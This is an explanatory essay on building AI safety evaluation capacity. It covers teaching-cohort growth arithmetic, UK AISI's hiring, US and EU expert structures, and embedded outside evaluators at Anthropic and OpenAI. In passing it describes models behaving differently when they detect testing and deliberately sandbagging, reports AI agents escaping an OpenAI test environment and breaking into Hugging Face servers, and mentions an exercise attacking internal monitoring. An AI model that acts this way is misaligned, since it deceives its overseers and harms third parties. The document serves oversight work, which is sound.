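# Building AI safety capacity by first staffing trainers, evaluators and auditors

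## The strategy, the roles and the arithmetic of training

Companies that build advanced AI systems, and governments that want to oversee those companies, need people who can test a system and judge whether its safeguards work. Few people can do this yet. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says governments and leading experts increasingly agree that there is an "AI evaluation gap" that needs to be closed promptly.

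One way to close the gap is to hire in sequence. An organisation first hires a small group of experts, the first cohort, who evaluate systems from the start and spend part of their time teaching. Their trainees become evaluators, auditors or operators of AI systems, and some begin to teach as well. The organisation recruits its wider staff from this growing pool. An alternative is to keep every available expert on testing full time and hope that universities and the job market supply the rest.

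No founding text seems to set out the whole sequence, though its parts are easy to find. Proposals for AI auditing include plans for training. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors learn both in formal courses and on the job, in teams drawn from several organisations, and that people without accreditation be allowed to take limited technical roles in the meantime. Government hiring has produced something like a first cohort. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began building an evaluation team in November 2023, soon described it as one of the largest in the world, and published its testing framework for others to use. The idea of multiplying the workforce through teaching comes mostly from talent programmes, which recruit newcomers to AI safety and find them mentors.

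Whether the first cohort should work in government or the private sector is also unsettled. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology commented on an AI developer's blueprint for regulation that relies on private assessors. The institute observed that somebody would have to create that profession from scratch, and that with only about five leading companies to assess, a government team might be faster and more independent.

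### Four roles and one finding

A trainer is an experienced practitioner who teaches others the work and judges when they can do it alone. An evaluator tests an AI system or a safeguard and reports the result. An auditor checks an organisation's claims and practices against a stated standard and gives an opinion. An operator builds, runs or monitors the system day to day and must act on what the others find.

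The field uses these terms more loosely. For Brundage and colleagues, evaluation covers any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it, while an audit is a systematic examination that gives outsiders assurance about a claim or a standard. An audit therefore usually includes evaluations, but test results alone are not an audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of integrated AI systems, required an audit to have an independent auditor, a standard and a system-level scope. Most of the published audits had no external auditor, and over half did not specify the auditor's role. More than 66% were concepts or proposals. The reviewers concluded that the audits looked more like evaluation than auditing.

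The difference is easier to see by following one finding through all four roles. Suppose a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. In this example, with invented numbers, it refuses dangerous requests in 98 of 100 test runs, but in only 80 after an evaluator rewrites the prompts to look like ordinary customer traffic.

To establish that the drop is real, the evaluator has to run both sets of prompts on the same model version with the same settings, check that the rewritten prompts are no easier or harder in other respects, and record everything so that others can repeat the comparison. Brundage and colleagues call the general concern ecological validity, meaning whether a test reflects the conditions in which people will use the system. They also warn of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms to avoid triggering a safety threshold.

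An auditor starts from the company's claims. If the company has told customers that its model refuses nearly all dangerous requests, the auditor checks whether that is true. The auditor also checks whether the tested version is the one on sale, and whether the company's own safety rules require a response when a test proves unreliable. AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do* proposes that, for very capable future systems, companies give external auditors their test results and deployment plans, and that the auditors publish a summary with an overall estimate of risk.

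The operator may already have a system in use. Its options include delaying the next release, restricting some functions, or monitoring live traffic, which contains no test for the model to detect. The operator also has to stop treating the 98% figure as evidence of safety, which may mean reversing decisions that colleagues made months earlier.

A trainer can use the episode as teaching material by having trainees read the transcripts without the conclusion, look for the cues that gave the test away, and build their own paired prompts under supervision. The rest of such a course would probably resemble the written guidance that UK AISI has described, which covers how to keep results comparable between evaluations, how to get a model's best performance, which logs to keep and how to deal with common bugs.

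The trainer must then decide who is ready. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories use, hidden where possible among routine cases so that the evaluator cannot tell which cases are tests. Hiding the tests is useful because people may perform differently when they know that someone is checking.

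### Independence and authority

An evaluator needs independence because its findings may cost the company money. Brundage and colleagues describe how a developer competes on capability and speed while deciding whether its own system is too risky to release, and how its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* makes independence from the vendor part of the definition of AI assurance. Fathom promotes private verification bodies, so it has an interest in this definition, but the reasoning does not depend on who offers it.

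An operator needs the authority to act, because a correct finding has no effect until someone with control over the system delays, restricts or repairs it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a design for a single project to build AI of general human ability. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and there would be protected channels for dissent. The proposal is untested, but it addresses a real weakness, since the people who watch a system most closely are often junior to those who set its release date.

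The two requirements conflict because authority over a product brings responsibility for its schedule, which an evaluator should not have. Yet both jobs need someone who can prompt a model well, read its logs and understand how the safeguards fit together, so both recruit from the same small pool. Separate job titles do little about the heavy overlap that Kalkar and colleagues report between qualified evaluators and the staff of leading AI companies, who share professional and social networks and "similar schools of thought" about risk.

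When the same person operates a system and tests it, they have less incentive to find faults, because a bad result delays their own release. If they do find a fault, they design the repair and then test it, probably with the same blind spots. Record-keeping is also likely to suffer, because someone who can fix a problem quietly has less reason to write it up. If it goes unrecorded, the auditor has nothing to check and the trainer has nothing to teach from. One advantage of combining the jobs is that an operator already knows where the system is fragile, while an outsider may need weeks to find out.

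Teaching complicates the separation further for the first cohort. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid verification bodies from selling repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate. Their model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the American law that bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to audit clients. Training a company's staff closely resembles advice, and a cohort that trains a company's operators and evaluates the company a year later is partly assessing its own teaching. Kalkar and colleagues also argue that a verification body cannot credibly certify its own evaluators. It would be safer for the cohort to train people for organisations it does not assess, and for a separate body to decide who has qualified.

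A strict version of this may be impractical while experts are scarce. Brundage and colleagues would let a recent employee of an AI company do narrow technical work on an audit as a subcontractor, but not lead it, and would have the auditors disclose the arrangement. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) contains a more modest tool, a matrix that records how involved each party is at each stage of a system's life. The matrix shows where a party has more than one role, though it cannot make anyone independent.

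### The growth formula

A simple formula shows how fast a teaching cohort could grow:

N(t+1) = N(t) × (1 − a + f·k·r)

Here N(t) is the number of qualified people in year t, a is yearly attrition (the share who leave), and f is the share of working time that qualified people spend teaching. A full-time trainer can take k trainees a year, and r is the share of trainees who finish and stay. Each qualified person therefore adds f·k·r new colleagues a year on average. If f·k·r is smaller than a, the group shrinks.

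In this example, which uses illustrative numbers rather than data, 20 experts spend half their time teaching (f = 0.5). Each full-time trainer can take four trainees (k = 4), 70% of trainees are retained (r = 0.7), and no experts leave. Each expert then adds 0.5 × 4 × 0.7 = 1.4 people a year, so the group grows by a factor of 2.4 annually, from 20 people in the first year to 48 in the second and about 115 in the third. They spend the other half of their time on evaluation, which gives 10, 24 and 58 person-years of testing in those three years. If the original 20 didn't teach, they would supply 20 person-years every year.

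| Illustration | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching: total evaluation so far (person-years) | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Half time teaching: people | 20 | 48 | 115 |
| Half time teaching: total evaluation so far | 10 | 34 | 92 |
| Half time teaching, 20% attrition: people | 20 | 44 | 97 |
| Half time teaching, 20% attrition: total evaluation so far | 10 | 32 | 80 |
| Quarter time teaching: total evaluation so far | 15 | 40.5 | 84 |

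The teaching cohort does more testing than the steady team from the second year, but its cumulative total does not pass the steady team's until the third. Attrition of 20% lowers the growth factor to 2.2 and leaves 97 people in the third year instead of 115, a drop of about 16%. Attrition arguably strengthens the case for teaching, because a team that loses a fifth of its members each year, trains nobody and cannot hire replacements shrinks from 20 people to 16 to about 13, for a three-year total of 49 person-years.

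The result is much more sensitive to k. If a full-time trainer can train only one person a year, as in a close apprenticeship, the teaching cohort needs about five years to catch up, even with no attrition. The value of r is also questionable. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, reports that the seven staff of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, have reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time jobs in the field. That is a very high k but an r of about one in seven, and some of the 1,000 would have found such jobs anyway. A programme is unlikely to combine the class size of an introductory course with the retention of an apprenticeship.

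The formula also assumes that a trainee can evaluate and teach at full strength after one year, but skill can be lost in each round of training. The share that survives a round is usually called fidelity, and trials in health care have tried to measure it. If fidelity is 0.8, the first cohort's trainees have 80% of the original skill, the second round has 64%, and the third has about half. In the example, that third round would arrive in the fourth year and make up roughly a fifth of some 276 people.

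If skill simply added up, the 115 people in the third year would be worth about 90 of the original experts, which would be a tolerable loss. But evaluation skill may not add up that way, because someone with half the skill may entirely miss a cue that shows the model it is being tested, and then sign a report saying the model passed.

In the example, teaching halves the testing done in the first year and leaves the two-year total 15% lower. If the most dangerous systems arrive later than that, the added capacity makes up for the lost testing several times over. If they arrive within two years, the cohort will have spent much of the critical period teaching instead of testing. Teaching less reduces this trade-off but doesn't remove it. When teaching takes a quarter of working time, the cohort is just ahead by the end of the second year, and even the best share for a two-year horizon, about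 one seventh, gives 41 person-years of testing against 40 with no teaching. Over two years, the case for teaching therefore has to rest on something other than the volume of testing, such as having trained people ready for an emergency.

### Capacity-building against direct work

People in AI safety have argued over the same trade-off in their own careers. Asya Bergal (2026), who works at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety formerly called Open Philanthropy, claims in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that many recent or prospective hires at research and testing organisations would have more impact if they founded or joined organisations that recruit and train others. Her main argument is that a person who brings one equally talented friend into the field for a whole career nearly doubles their own lifetime contribution, and does so in a little time. She notes that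 this depends on how good the person's direct work would have been and on how easily talented people change course.

Her evidence concerns the second condition. In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about the four main influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that her team funded; university groups were the most common, at 25%. Bergal points out that her team found respondents partly through those same organisations, that people may have had the funder in mind when they answered, and that the results mostly reflect 2020 to 2022. The survey is decent evidence that programmes can steer careers, but it did not measure whether they can produce competent evaluators.

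80,000 Hours reaches much the same conclusion, though it is one of the funded organisations and so hardly independent. It reports that two training organisations estimate about 2,000 research fellows will go through AI safety programmes in 2026, compared with about 300 fellows in everything else. It also acknowledges drawbacks for people who switch, including lower median pay, no clear career path and credentials that count for less outside the field.

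Bergal's post includes comments from two leaders of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Buck Shlegeris, its chief executive, did not know how many of the people she had in mind could run such an organisation. Ryan Greenblatt, its chief scientist, agreed with her but put more weight on capacity-building by people who still do research. His version is close to a first cohort that splits its time between research and capacity-building.

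One reader who replied to the post on the forum LessWrong had met dozens of people who seemed to be under pressure to work on AI whatever their skills, and asked why someone with a decade of experience in public health or in feeding the homeless should give it up. The answers were that AI safety also needs managers, recruiters and operations staff, and that two doctors from public health now do exceptional work in the field. The second answer is limited evidence because it rests on only two people.

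Another worry was that some trainees go on to make AI systems more capable. A defender cited figures from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with research mentors, in which 49% of alumni worked on alignment or control, 29% did independent alignment research and 1.4% worked on capabilities. A later comment, evidently from someone at MATS, gave a much less favorable ratio of 8 safety jobs to 1 capabilities job. The same commenter thought that one new safety researcher might offset as many as 100 new capabilities researchers, and the argument depends mostly on that guess. The growth formula cannot settle this, because it treats trainees who leave as having no effect, while the objection is that some of them do harm.

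A harsher form of the objection concerns past capacity-building. One commenter wrote that, loosely speaking, it led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that its effect so far has therefore probably been strongly negative. Others replied that it also deserves credit for the whole movement concerned about catastrophic risk, without which the world would face the same systems with less understanding. Neither side can observe what would have happened otherwise. A more modest version of the objection still applies to the narrower job of training evaluators, since teachers do not control where their students go.

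The objection closest to the arithmetic was about time. A commenter who expected AI to outperform top human experts around 2028 guessed that half of the people entering AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. The commenter would therefore put less effort into recruiting beginners. Some replied that most people in the field matter more through policy, communication or judgement than through research, and the commenter agreed that the argument was much weaker for policy and communication. Another reply was that newcomers often do useful work within a year, so capacity-building looks good even on very short timelines. The formula assumes the same one-year lag, but with half the cohort's time spent teaching, the total amount of evaluation is still behind until the third year.

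## Government expert teams in the UK, the US and the EU

In June 2023 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join that April. The government then put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of a new taskforce with an initial £100 million. According to the official announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. The government modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured the country's COVID-19 vaccines. Hogarth's team became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

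### Whom the UK hired, and on what terms

Hogarth hired senior people first. In its first progress report, after 11 weeks, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) listed researchers with experience at organisations such as DeepMind, Microsoft and Redwood Research. Yarin Gal, who leads a machine learning group at Oxford, agreed to become research director and kept his university post. David Krueger of Cambridge helped to plan the research. The advisory board included AI scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and security officials such as the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from the Prime Minister's office, and Hogarth wrote that building the civil service team had been as important as building the technical one.

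The taskforce measured its progress in combined years of frontier AI experience. Its second report, published in October, gave a total of 150 years (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The third report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), added a headcount and a target of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024. Later figures come from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) and its web page about itself.

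| Date | Technical staff | Combined frontier AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years |
| September 2023 | – | over 50 years |
| October 2023 | – | 150 years |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 years |
| May 2024 | over 30 | – |
| June 2026 | over 100 | – |

From February 2024 to June 2026 the technical staff grew by an average factor of nearly 1.9 a year. That is not far below the 2.4 in the earlier example of a teaching cohort, but the growth seems to have come mostly from recruiting people who already had experience. The taskforce's measure, total years of experience, also favoured such recruits. Someone who arrives from DeepMind with ten years' experience adds ten times as much to the total as a newcomer whom the team trains for a year. An organisation that wanted its first cohort to teach would need a different measure, such as the number of people who can now run an evaluation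 alone.

The first experts did help the team grow in another way, by attracting colleagues. Hogarth recalls that in July 2023 a potential recruit doubted that the taskforce would ever hire someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined about half a year later as a research director, and Hogarth promptly used Irving's name and those of other senior staff to advertise the vacancies.

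Pay was the main obstacle. The taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join, and admitted that "we can't compete on compensation". Instead, it offered the mission and access to models and computing power. The salaries are still high for the civil service. Recent advertisements put most offers between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a base salary and a technical allowance. In one senior post, the allowance (£76,230) was larger than the base (£68,770). UK AISI also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, think the institute has been effective at bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector.

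Some experts worked with the taskforce without becoming civil servants. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang agreed to join on secondment (a temporary loan of staff) to develop tests of social effects. They had founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways to govern new technology. Partner organisations provided other experts. Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's Codex coding model, was to lead work on cyber risks. The taskforce had 11 partners by October 2023, and Hogarth counted more than 20 by February 2024.

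Under these arrangements, skilled people started work within weeks, but some soon left. Krueger returned to academia after six months. In October the taskforce announced the arrival of Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on evaluating social harms, but by February she and the institute had agreed to collaborate in other ways. A secondee or visiting professor can teach colleagues a great deal in six months if teaching is part of the job. The progress reports describe what these people would research and build, with little about whom they would teach.

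The institute has also relied on a few senior people. Jade Leung came from OpenAI in October 2023, became chief technology officer the next year and later also advised the Prime Minister on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reported that she would step back from both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons, while staying on as vice-chair. Ilott was director at the institute's first anniversary, and Adam Beaumont was director by the end of 2025. De Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors that November. Such turnover is probably normal for a young organisation in a competitive market, but it is also a reason to have deputies learn the senior jobs before anyone leaves.

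### Separation from the companies

Taxpayers fund UK AISI, and it does not build the systems it tests, which separates evaluators from operators more cleanly than a contract with an AI company could. The taskforce said from the start that a neutral third party should develop evaluations, so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". It applied the department's usual policy on conflicts of interest and the standard civil service rules on what jobs people may take after they leave.

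The institute's staff are less separate from the companies. Leung and Irving both worked at OpenAI, Irving also worked at Google DeepMind, and the institute tests both companies' models. Kalkar and colleagues described this overlap, which a government that wanted experienced staff in 2023 could hardly have avoided. The institute also does research with the companies. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists a partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications. Such work teaches evaluators how the systems behave, but it may also make them reluctant to publish a damaging result about a partner.

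The institute's greatest weakness is its access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make a company hand one over. In *Our First Year* (November 2024), Ilott and Leung welcomed the government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called critical to its power and independence. Two years later, the institute still depended on companies' goodwill for access.

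The risk became visible in autumn 2026. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The institute disclosed that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. He said that a country which relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Losing access would deprive a first cohort of practice as well as results, because trainees cannot learn to test the newest systems without using them.

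### Published tools and hands-on training

UK AISI has shared its methods widely, most visibly through Inspect, a software library for running evaluations that it made free to use in May 2024. Testers use Inspect to give a model a set of tasks and score its answers, without having to write the software for this themselves. Ilott and Leung reported that by November other governments and some leading AI developers were using it, and that the institute was releasing dozens of ready-made evaluations to run on it. Beaumont's review also lists tools for cyber tests and for experiments on controlling AI systems. In June 2026 UK AISI released parts of the wider research software behind its evaluations as an "Engineering Playbook".

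This is good evidence that the tools are useful, but training someone requires an expert who watches them work and corrects their mistakes. Inspect can help a newcomer run a test the way an expert would, and may save the expert weeks of explaining the setup. It cannot show whether the model has detected that it is being tested, or whether a low score reflects a weak model or a badly written prompt. The number of users therefore doesn't show how many people can evaluate a model well.

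Work with other countries is closer to training. The UK and the US agreed in April 2024 to make their testing compatible, and Ilott and Leung reported several joint exercises in the months that followed. Two teams testing the same model can compare methods and find each other's errors, although the institute's account does not describe how the teams divided the work. A partnership with Canada's institute was meant to open routes for secondments. techUK (2024), a trade association, also mentions a separate exchange programme that funds AI safety researchers from either country to spend time in the other. Such exchanges could pass on practical judgement, but the announcements give no figures for how many people took up a secondment or exchange.

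Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help. Prime Minister Andy Burnham later said in 10 Downing Street's November 2026 statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that he was opening up the institute's expertise to other countries. How the institute staffs this work will determine whether it produces foreign evaluators or only British evaluations of more systems.

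The clearest examples of training inside the UK government are the exercises and briefings that Beaumont describes, in which the institute and its national security partners helped teams across government plan for new AI capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. Officials who have rehearsed a crisis will know whom to call and which decisions cannot wait when they must act on a finding. The exercises did not teach evaluation, so these officials would still need somebody else to test the model. A sectoral regulator, such as one for medicines or financial services, would also need some skill in evaluation, because it has to judge whether a company's test results answer the regulator's legal questions.

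### The US center and the idea of a reserve

The closest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. The department renamed it in June 2025 and asked it to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. Like its British counterpart, the center was set up to work with companies by agreement, and NIST is not a regulator.

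The UK's team is the best funded. Mint's *AI oversight*, a commentary from September 2026, put the American agency's budget at $10 million a year and UK AISI's at about £66 million, more than six times as much even before converting pounds to dollars. The gap has probably widened since, because the UK government announced a further £120 million for the institute in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Budgets are a rough guide to skill, since a small centre inside a large measurement agency can borrow scientists and laboratories. But $10 million a year would not hire many experts when the British institute, with much more money, says it cannot match private pay.

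One American proposal, *Building AI Surge Capacity*, would bring outside experts into government quickly during a crisis. Members of such a reserve keep their ordinary jobs, so the government pays little for them between emergencies and their skills stay current. Forty reservists who serve for three months supply ten person-years of work, as much testing as the 20-person teaching cohort in the earlier example supplies in its first year.

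However, a reserve serves a different purpose from a teaching cohort. When the emergency ends, the reservists leave, and the government gains little lasting expertise unless others have worked with them and learned from them. Many of the best candidates also work for AI companies, perhaps including the one whose system caused the crisis. Reservists have to resolve such conflicts of interest in days, rather than the months a permanent evaluator has to prepare for them. Security clearance also causes delays. One senior UK AISI post requires a clearance for which applicants need at least two years' residence in the UK, and a government would need to begin such checks before an attack.

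The UK taskforce of 2023 shows how quickly a government can build expertise. In 11 weeks, it went from three years of combined experience to more than 50 by drawing on professors, partner organisations and secondees. It had the Prime Minister's backing and an international summit as a deadline. That pace is impressive, but 11 weeks would be a long time in an emergency that unfolded over days. The government kept this expertise by turning the taskforce into a permanent institute within months. A country with only a reserve of experts would still need a small permanent team to maintain the list, run exercises with the experts, and know which systems and officials they should see on the first day.

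### The EU's shared experts

Each of the European Union's 27 member states has its own authorities to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Few of these states could recruit a team like the British one, so four of the Act's articles set out a way to combine national staff with a shared pool of experts.

Article 68 of the EU AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts selected by the European Commission. Members must have current expertise in AI, be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and publish a declaration of interests. Much of their work is for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They can alert it to a possible systemic risk, help it develop ways to evaluate models, and advise it on which models need the strictest rules. They can also support national authorities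 that ask for help.

Article 69 lets member states call on the panel's experts for their own enforcement, though they may have to pay a fee. The Commission must set the fees with the aim of giving every country effective access, since small states with few staff may be the least able to pay. Article 84 adds testing support structures, which are closer to shared laboratories. The Commission designates them to test AI systems and give technical advice when authorities request it.

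Article 70 prevents governments from relying on the shared pool alone. Each national authority must have enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and the relevant standards. Member states must review these needs every year and report on their authorities' resources every two years. The Act does not say how many people are enough, so a country could argue that three capable officials meet the duty, and that claim would be hard to disprove until the officials missed a problem.

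The EU's legal framework was in place before most of the experts and staff it calls for. The Commission adopted detailed rules for the panel in March 2025 and invited applications for its 60 places that June. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and many missed the date. A government can give this role to an existing telecoms or data protection regulator in a day, but the regulator may then need years to find or train the staff that Article 70 describes.

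Sixty experts for 27 countries is just over two per country, and they also spend time on the AI Office's work. Most would presumably keep other jobs. If several countries opened difficult cases in the same month, they would compete for the same few people, and two authorities that consulted the same expert might make the same mistake. A panel this size is better suited to a few hard questions each year than to routine supervision.

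None of the four articles requires the experts to teach. Article 66 of the Act gives the European AI Board, a body of national representatives, a role in helping authorities develop expertise and assess their staff's training needs. The panel could still become a first cohort if the Commission asked its members to work on national cases beside local officials instead of sending back written opinions. An official who has watched an expert examine a company's test results closely may be able to handle the next case without help, which would also reduce demand on the panel.

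### Central teams and ordinary regulators

A central team can leave other regulators dependent on it. A regulator that sends all its technical questions to the central team has little reason to hire anyone who could answer them, and after a few years it may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. Its questions may also have to wait behind the team's other work. In November 2026 alone, the Prime Minister offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluation of their models, and the institute was due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. A medicines regulator with a question about a diagnostic tool would be competing with all of this for the institute's time.

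A central team's tests may also not cover what a regulator needs to know. UK AISI concentrates on severe risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse and loss of control. Ilott and Leung stress that its tests are not safety certificates and that the institute never endorses a model as safe. A report on whether an AI system can write malicious software will give a bank supervisor little help in judging whether a lending model built on it treats applicants fairly.

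The argument for keeping scarce experts in one team is that spreading them thinly would waste them. In February 2024 UK AISI had 23 technical researchers. If the government had divided them among ten regulators, each would have had two or three, too few to do what the institute does. Ilott and Leung describe automated question sets, attacks on the model by specialists in each threat, and trials that measure whether AI helps people complete harmful tasks. The test suites took thousands of hours to build. Ten small teams would each have had to build much of this, and AI companies would probably not have given all ten access to unreleased models. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models and, working with OpenAI and Anthropic, had found dozens of weaknesses in the two companies' safeguards against biological misuse.

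This reply is convincing for the most difficult tests and for the early years, but it is a much weaker reason to keep all the expertise in one place once the team has grown. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, so it could lend ten people to regulators for a year and give up less than a tenth of its technical capacity. Each could help the host regulator with live cases and train two or three of its staff to read an evaluation critically, commission a new one and recognise when a company's evidence is irrelevant. The regulator would still depend on the institute for the hardest testing.

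The same reasoning applies in the EU, where Article 70 already requires some local skill. It may even apply to proposed legislation that would have government evaluate AI systems only until private auditors are ready. In each case, the central experts need protected time for teaching, because urgent testing will otherwise take all of it. A sensible first step would be to require regulators and the central team to second staff to each other, and to count how many of those people can later work unaided.

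## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

UK AISI tests AI models from outside the companies that build them, and it sees what those companies agree to show. In September 2026, under pressure after a summer of incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In the most serious incident, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

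In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the industry to improve its models more slowly and committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the same day that his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, and critics later cited that phrase when criticizing him.

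An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access to its internal systems. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists what such a person can do that an ordinary tester cannot: watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and question employees directly. They can then check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. This work is also the best practical experience available to a first cohort, since a frontier model in training can be watched only from inside the company. People with that experience could become unusually good trainers, if the terms of their access let them teach.

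### Who controls publication

The pledges left open what the evaluators could publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a mid-October Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over this because they feared for their trade secrets. The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Suppose a company finds a training method that doubles its rate of progress. Competitors would want the method, and an evaluator could hardly explain why the risk is rising without describing it.

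The main evaluator in the talks was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. On 14 October it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open.

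Evaluators have little bargaining power because the companies choose whom to admit. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies also approved which non-public information METR could disclose. An evaluator who fights every deletion may not be invited back, even after winning the argument, so a right to object is less useful in practice than it appears.

### Anthropic's terms

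Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question a redaction in public as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

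Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. METR is in the third tier, with similar publication rights and much deeper access.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report. NDTV reports that Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and wider publication rights. Trainees move from small tasks to large ones in a similar way, and it is sensible for a company to be careful with information about weapons. But the company under evaluation decides which evaluators get more access.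 Kalkar and colleagues argued that a verification body cannot credibly certify its own evaluators, and a company is in an even worse position to certify the people who evaluate it.

Under the agreement of 18 September, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the large consultancy Accenture, will lead the work of testing Anthropic's models, attacking them to find weaknesses and checking their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Either sum is more than UK AISI would spend in that time at its recent budget. If much of the money goes on hiring and training, this could become the largest attempt so far to create AI evaluators, although neither company has said how many people it aims to train.

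Anthropic will also be paying the firm that evaluates it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's October update says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can reasonably argue that it does not depend on Anthropic, because a firm of its size could survive losing Anthropic's fees, while a small testing laboratory might not.

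The fees are only part of the conflict. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. If its evaluators concluded that a widely used model was unsafe, its consultants might have to explain this to clients who were using the model on their advice. The ban that Kalkar and colleagues proposed on advising assessed companies would not remove this conflict, because these clients are not the companies being assessed. Removing it would require barring evaluators from any business that depends on the assessed company's products. That would exclude most large consultancies, which are also the firms best able to hire and train hundreds of people quickly.

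### METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is moving

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems greatly accelerate the development of their successors, dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly.

METR's November study was separate from the embedded programme and began well before it, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR staff worked on the study at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic's announcement on 15 October that it had "started" to give METR access referred to the embedded programme. The two organisations had also worked together for at least a year. METR lists an October 2025 review of an Anthropic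 report on sabotage risks, more reviews in the following March and May, and a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring. The November study therefore shows what deep access can produce, but it is not a test of the terms announced in October.

The study was small, with about two and a half full-time people working for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

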